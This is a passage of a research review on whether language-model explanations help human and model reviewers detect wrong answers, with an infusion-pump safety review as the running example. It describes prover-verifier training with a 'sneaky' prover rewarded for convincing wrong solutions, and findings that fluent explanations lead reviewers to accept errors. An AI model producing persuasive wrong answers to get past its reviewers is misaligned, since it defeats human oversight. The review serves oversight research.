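Explanations helped most in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 80 university students into four groups of 20 and gave each student ten logical reasoning questions along with a model's answers, six of which were right.

| | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
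|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer alone** | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| **Model's explanation** | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| **Expert's explanation** | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| **Model's probabilities** | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The last column counts only students who rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the right one. It excludes students who rejected that answer but chose another wrong one, so the false acceptance rate may be lower than the column suggests.

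Students accepted more of the model's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones when they had its explanations. They also did better than the model, which was right only 60% of the time. The improvement in accuracy is large, but the evidence that students corrected more errors is less certain. The paper reports the same test statistic for both results, probably because one was copied by mistake.

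The same team had found quite different results with picture puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and 100 students had to choose the shape that completed the pattern. Students were right 53.5% of the time with the model's answer alone, 57.0% with its explanation and 60.5% with the probability of each option. They corrected 16.2% of the model's errors when they saw an explanation and 37.5% when they saw probabilities.

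The second difference looks large, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the explanations and probabilities came from different models. In an earlier version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors, and that displays of uncertainty work significantly better. In the current version, they describe the advantage of probabilities as a pattern that was not significant, and conclude that no form of support is best for every task. This more cautious conclusion fits the results better.

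A smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle separated the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, then saw an explanation in words or as a heatmap. They could change their choice at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. When the model was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

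On the law questions, the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so displaying the probability was little use as a warning. A company that wants to show its engineers a confidence score should first check that the score tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

### Length and layout

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied explanation length with 24 professionals from fields including finance, healthcare and logistics. Each person judged 15 of GPT-5's answers to questions from a critical-thinking test that employers use. The researchers had made seven of the answers wrong by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning as it was.

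The professionals rejected an estimated 25% of the wrong answers when the text was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. Each length had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so one unusually easy question could account for the ideal length that the title suggests. The researchers also sorted the answers by word count afterwards rather than controlling their length, and the longest had only 150 words, far fewer than a hazard analysis.

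The high rate of false acceptance is more worrying than the effect of length. The professionals accepted between 46% and 75% of the wrong answers, even though the conclusion in each one contradicted the reasoning just above it. Some noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the page to make such contradictions easier to see. An engineer could go further and read the three reasons given for the pump with the conclusion hidden, decide what they support, and only then look at the conclusion.

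Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting an answer: the answer alone, a plain series of steps, a plan followed by its execution, a sequence of smaller problems, a reusable template filled in for the case, and the most common answer from several attempts with a score for how many agreed. Fifty people used them on problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The researchers planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in 42 of the texts and asked participants to find it.

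People preferred layouts that included a plan or split the task into smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors with plain steps. With the preferred layouts, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they tended to trust these layouts without wanting to verify them. The assurance-case tree described earlier made it easier to see that claim B had poor support, but a neat diagram might similarly make an engineer less inclined to open the bench-test report. None of the six layouts was an assurance case, so a manufacturer would have to test this on its own reviewers.

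### Can the reader check the steps?

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps when it lets people check the answer, which accounts for much of this evidence. A law question contains all the facts a reader needs, and each step of an explanation refers to words on the page. In the factual quiz, the explanation mostly added claims that participants couldn't check without opening a source. With the picture puzzles, they could compare a description with the shapes, but turning sentences back into patterns is hard.

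The exam experiment partly supports this idea. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Among those who thought they could with more time, one-sided explanations raised accuracy from 47.4% to 61.0%. Among those who said they couldn't solve it at all, accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 51.2%. This difference is consistent with people needing some knowledge to check an argument. But full traces helped both groups about equally, and the groups are small.

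Other results don't fit so well. Explanations by human experts should have been at least as easy to check as the model's, but they helped much less with the law questions. This may be partly because students rated the model's explanations as clearer. The professionals in the study of length could have caught every error by comparing two parts of a short text, but usually didn't.

A reader who can check an explanation's steps still has to do so, and a fluent explanation can make checking seem unnecessary.

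### From exam questions to safety reviews

Few participants in these experiments resemble safety engineers. Most were students or members of the public who do online studies for small payments. The professionals in Friedman and colleagues' study come closest, since most of them regularly analyse information or make decisions at work, but they judged logic questions outside their fields. Their results still suggest that professional experience alone doesn't protect people from accepting a contradictory answer.

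A trained reviewer has advantages that should lower the false acceptance rate. In the exam experiment, people who said they already knew the answer judged the model correctly 80% of the time without any explanation. An engineer also has days instead of minutes, can open the company's files and talk to colleagues, and has more at stake than the participants' 25 cents.

Other differences make the engineer's task harder. In most of these experiments, the model got between 40% and 50% of its answers wrong, so an alert participant soon found an error. Current models are probably wrong much less often in routine assessments, and an engineer who has approved fifty good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully. The exam questions also had a single correct answer, and the page usually contained all the information needed to reach it. None of these experiments tested whether people notice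 what an explanation leaves out, such as claim B in the pump answer.

The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to safety reviews. The direction of some effects is more likely to carry over, especially people's tendency to accept fluent explanations of wrong answers and to not open the sources. Regulators worry about automation bias because of similar behaviour.

A manufacturer can test how a model's explanations affect its own engineers' decisions. It could plant an error in some old assessments with known outcomes, remove an important hazard from others, and mix them all into the normal workload. Engineers should know that such tests take place, but not which files are involved, and the company must withdraw the altered files before anyone acts on them. If each engineer reviews some files with the model's explanation and others without it, the company can see whether the explanation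 increases the difference between how often engineers accept sound assessments and how often they accept flawed ones. The company would need several hundred reviews of flawed files to detect a modest difference, but far fewer to find out that its engineers are approving half of those files.

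## Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

A manufacturer that plants errors in old assessments will learn how often its engineers accept flawed files. It is harder to tell how much the explanation affected their decisions, because some engineers would have spotted the flaw anyway. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, based on error verifiability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The score quantifies Fok and Weld's idea that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer.

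### Balanced verifiability

A rater, who can be a person or a language model, judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the explanation. A rater then judges the same answer with the explanation. The score, called balanced verifiability, averages the accuracy of this later judgement over four groups of answers:

balanced verifiability = ¼ × [v(wrong, accepted) + v(wrong, rejected) + v(right, rejected) + v(right, accepted)]

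Here v(wrong, accepted) is the share of correct judgements with the explanation, among wrong answers that the rater accepted without it. The other three terms are defined the same way.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 90% of them right, and a rater accepts every answer that comes with an explanation.

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, first accepted** | 40 | 0 |
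| **Wrong, first rejected** | 60 | 0 |
| **Right, first rejected** | 100 | 100 |
| **Right, first accepted** | 800 | 800 |

The rater's plain accuracy is 900/1,000, or 90%, even though they checked nothing. Balanced verifiability is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A rater who rejects everything also scores 0.5, as does one who ignores the explanations and repeats every first judgement.

A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the explanation helped, because people and models can judge the same answer differently on two occasions. If a rater has an independent 80% chance of being right each time, all four terms will be about 0.8 even with a useless explanation. A company could allow for this by having some raters judge twice without the explanation.

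The equal weights also suit safety work poorly. An explanation that exposes every wrong answer but causes raters to reject half the right ones scores 0.75, the same as one that confirms every right answer but exposes only half the wrong ones. For the pump, the second explanation is far more dangerous, so a manufacturer should look at the four numbers separately.

### Accuracy and verifiability

Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They first followed two open models through the stages of their training. The table shows results for one of them, Tulu 3.1 8B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

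| Training stage | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Wrong answers exposed after the rater first accepted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 32.4% | 0.737 | 70.3% |
| **Trained on example answers** | 65.9% | 0.854 | 71.7% |
| **Trained on preferences between answers** | 82.2% | 0.823 | 60.2% |
| **Final model** | 88.2% | 0.839 | 65.6% |

Training on example answers raised verifiability for both models on all four benchmarks. In the later stages, accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, while verifiability changed by between −0.02 and +0.05. Zhu and colleagues describe verifiability as stagnant, which is true only of these later stages. They suggest that training on preferences makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers, which removes clues that a rater could have used.

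They also compared seven finished models. Four of them did as follows on the same maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Exposed, if first accepted | Still rejected, if first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 7B** | 75.4% | 0.760 | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| **Tulu 3.1 8B** | 88.2% | 0.788 | 50.6% | 76.8% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22.3% | 42.9% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 26.3% |

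The last two columns cover only wrong answers, where the more accurate models lose most of their verifiability. When raters who had correctly rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 saw the model's explanation, they accepted the answer about three times in four.

Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on harder competition problems, where it was 90.3% accurate and had the highest verifiability of the seven models, at 0.833. Qwen3, one of the four models the researchers call "frontier", has only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison isn't simply between large and small models. The best models made few mistakes on the 200 questions in each benchmark, so their scores on wrong answers are less certain.

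### Are the remaining errors just harder to spot?

A stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors may be subtle ones that no explanation would expose. In that case, a low score reflects the subtlety of the errors more than the quality of the model's explanations.

The four groups control for this only roughly. They separate wrong answers that a rater could reject unaided from those it couldn't, but errors within a group can still differ a lot. Some correct first rejections may also have been lucky, especially on hard questions. The raters could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before the first judgement, but had to answer immediately when they saw the explanation. A rater that can't write out its reasoning first will detect a glaring contradiction more easily than a subtle mistake.

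Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a better control in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve the same problems many times and measured how often each model rejected the others' wrong solutions. To make the comparison fair, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In a separate analysis, problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often raters caught wrong solutions.

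Harder questions are therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often produce contradictions or other surface errors, while stronger models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. But two models can give different wrong answers to the same problem, so even this study doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. A better test would pair the same wrong answer with explanations from several models.

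In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used only problems that all 12 of their models had solved, to avoid differences in errors. They gave weaker models part of each reasoning trace and checked whether those models could finish the problem. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most helpful traces came from a model ranked third for accuracy, and the second most helpful from one ranked eighth.

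The better model is still safer overall, even when reviewers miss a larger share of its errors, so these results don't give a manufacturer a reason to choose a weaker one. In the GSM8K results, raters with explanations accepted between 74% and 93% of DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers, depending on their first judgement, and between 28% and 53% of OLMo 2's. But DeepSeek-V3 was wrong only 4.1% of the time, compared with 24.6% for OLMo 2, so accepted wrong answers made up 3 to 4% of all DeepSeek-V3's answers and 7 to 13% of OLMo 2's. Human review does, however, add less protection than its users might expect.

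### What improved the explanations

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the explanations without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a professional style and simpler wording each lowered verifiability on GSM8K, by 0.015 to 0.080. On the competition problems, the change in verifiability ranged from −0.017 to +0.030.

Hedging also made little difference. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, using its word probabilities, its stated confidence or the probability it assigned to its answer being true. They then rewrote the least confident answers to sound uncertain. If the model's confidence had been a good guide to its errors, hedging only some answers should have worked best. Usually the best choice was to hedge all of them or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

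Comparing several answers worked better in mathematics. A model compared the explanation with other answers to the same question, noted where they disagreed, and rewrote the explanation to show the doubtful steps. This raised verifiability for all three models tested, by 0.024 to 0.061 on the competition problems and 0.027 to 0.083 on GSM8K. For Tulu on GSM8K, raters caught 61% of the wrong answers they had first accepted, up from 42%.

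The method didn't work reliably for factual questions, where the change ranged from −0.069 to +0.036. When two calculations disagree, a reader can often find the faulty step, but if two explanations give different dates for an event, the reader needs to look the date up. Comparing answers also doesn't expose a mistake that all of them contain.

In tests on factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in an explanation and added a visible note wherever a claim was wrong or impossible to verify. Verifiability rose by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The checker was much stronger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models it checked. A company that already uses the best available model may not have a stronger one to check it.

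The notes can also mislead reviewers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gave model reviewers physics solutions together with a supposedly certified answer. The reviewers flagged a solution about 66 percentage points less often when that answer matched its wrong conclusion, and 58 points more often when it contradicted a correct one. A wrong note on the pump assessment might have a similar effect on an engineer who assumes someone has already checked the work.

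A checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer if the same model wrote it. In a test with medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even when the author wasn't identified. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, so a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70 to 90% of its own.

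Another option is to tell reviewers where the model usually fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that teaching people a model's failure patterns helped them anticipate its mistakes, but found no such benefit in the joint accuracy of the person and the model. People may correctly decide not to rely on an answer without being able to work out the right one. For the pump engineer, recognizing an unreliable answer is often enough, because a doubtful assessment can go back for more work.

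### Do the model raters stand in for people?

Zhu and colleagues checked their method with 19 university students and 40 answers to competition maths problems. Half of the answers were correct. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with one. Accuracy was 83.6% without explanations and 80.9% with them.

The difference is about four judgements out of 152. If we treat the judgements as independent, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. The students had also passed a test in judging maths solutions, so many could probably check the answers without help. The study gives no sign that explanations helped these students, but it can't show that they did harm.

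The students' judgements agreed moderately with the models'. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.48 without explanations and 0.50 with them. Because half the answers were right, a score of 0.50 means a student and a model agreed about 75% of the time.

Even this may overstate how similar the students and models are. With explanations, the students were right about 81% of the time and the models about 85%. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree in 0.81 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.15 = 72% of cases, because both are usually right. The observed agreement is only slightly higher, so it is weak evidence that the same explanations mislead both. The large effects on model raters may not carry over to engineers.

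### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers could also train a model to produce explanations that expose its errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They had noticed that training a model only for correct answers made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable.

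Their method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover plays one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
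3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, and the next round begins.

The sneaky role prevents the prover from succeeding through style alone. If a confident tone convinces the verifier, the sneaky prover will use it too, and the verifier will learn to ignore it. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects all wrong solutions.

To see whether people benefit too, the researchers gave 75 paid reviewers 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over successive rounds, the reviewers judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, and more of them were correct.

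But the prover was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. Kim and Lee instead train one model to solve the problem and another, the translator, to turn the solution into a form that a verifier can check. In their tests with small, old models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the usual way. They acknowledge that the usual prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

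A translated solution is a post-rationalisation by design, since a different model writes it after the solver has finished. This hardly matters for a maths problem. The method would be harder to extend to safety assessments, because training needs thousands of problems with known answers, and a manufacturer has few past updates whose safety is certain. Training also produces a sneaky prover, a model that writes convincing wrong answers, and a company would have to keep this model away from real files.

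### Facts that would expose a wrong "acceptable"

The worst flaw in the pump answer is an omission, and people are bad at noticing omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the explanations that had none.

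Reviewers therefore need to be given the missing facts. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this with model verifiers and a set of false answers that claimed more than the evidence showed. The verifiers rejected all the false answers only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether each answer was correct. When they were asked whether each answer was supported, which is what citation verifiers check, they did not reject them all, even with the facts.

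More reasoning is a poor substitute for evidence. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) found that once a model verifier had the evidence and the proposed answer, adding an accurate rationale barely changed its results.

A fact can expose a wrong verdict only if it would probably be different for a safe update. The table applies this test to the pump.

| Fact | Would it differ if the update were unsafe? |
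|---|---|
| The alarm sounds in time when flow drops below 80% | Only if the alarm itself is faulty |
| Pumps with the old threshold caused no recorded injuries | Probably not, because the old alarm protected those patients |
| How often flow fell to between 80% and 90%, and what nurses did about it | Yes, if patients were safe only because the alarm brought a nurse |
| How long such a shortfall could last without an alarm | Yes, because harm depends on the total amount of missing drug |
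| Which drugs hospitals use in the pump, and what shortfall each patient group can tolerate | Yes, if any group can't tolerate a 20% shortfall |

The model's original answer includes the bench-test result and the lack of injuries, but both could easily look the same whether the update was safe or unsafe. The other three facts might change the engineer's mind.

Comparing several answers could help find errors. If the engineer runs the request ten times and two answers mention patients left without an alarm, the tool should show that objection in full. Reporting only that eight of the ten answers were "acceptable" would hide the most useful information. A claim-level check could note that no evidence supports the claim about nurses, but like a citation check, it would miss the patients left without an alarm.

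The engineer could also list the facts needed for a decision before reading the model's reasons. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that model judges rejected 13% more wrong answers when they had to answer the question themselves first, and 25% more when told to judge conservatively. Nobody has shown that engineers would improve as much, but writing the list takes only a few minutes.

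There will be too many added facts for the engineer to check them all. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which a person accepts a claim after a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing an error. Choosing what to check at random can provide that known chance. Suppose the assessment lists 60 drugs for which a 20% shortfall is harmless, and is wrong about one. Checking ten at random has only a 10/60, or 17%, chance of finding the error. If six are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 68%. Random checks are therefore likely to expose careless work but will probably miss a single dangerous exception, so the engineer should also check the drugs where a shortfall would do the most harm.
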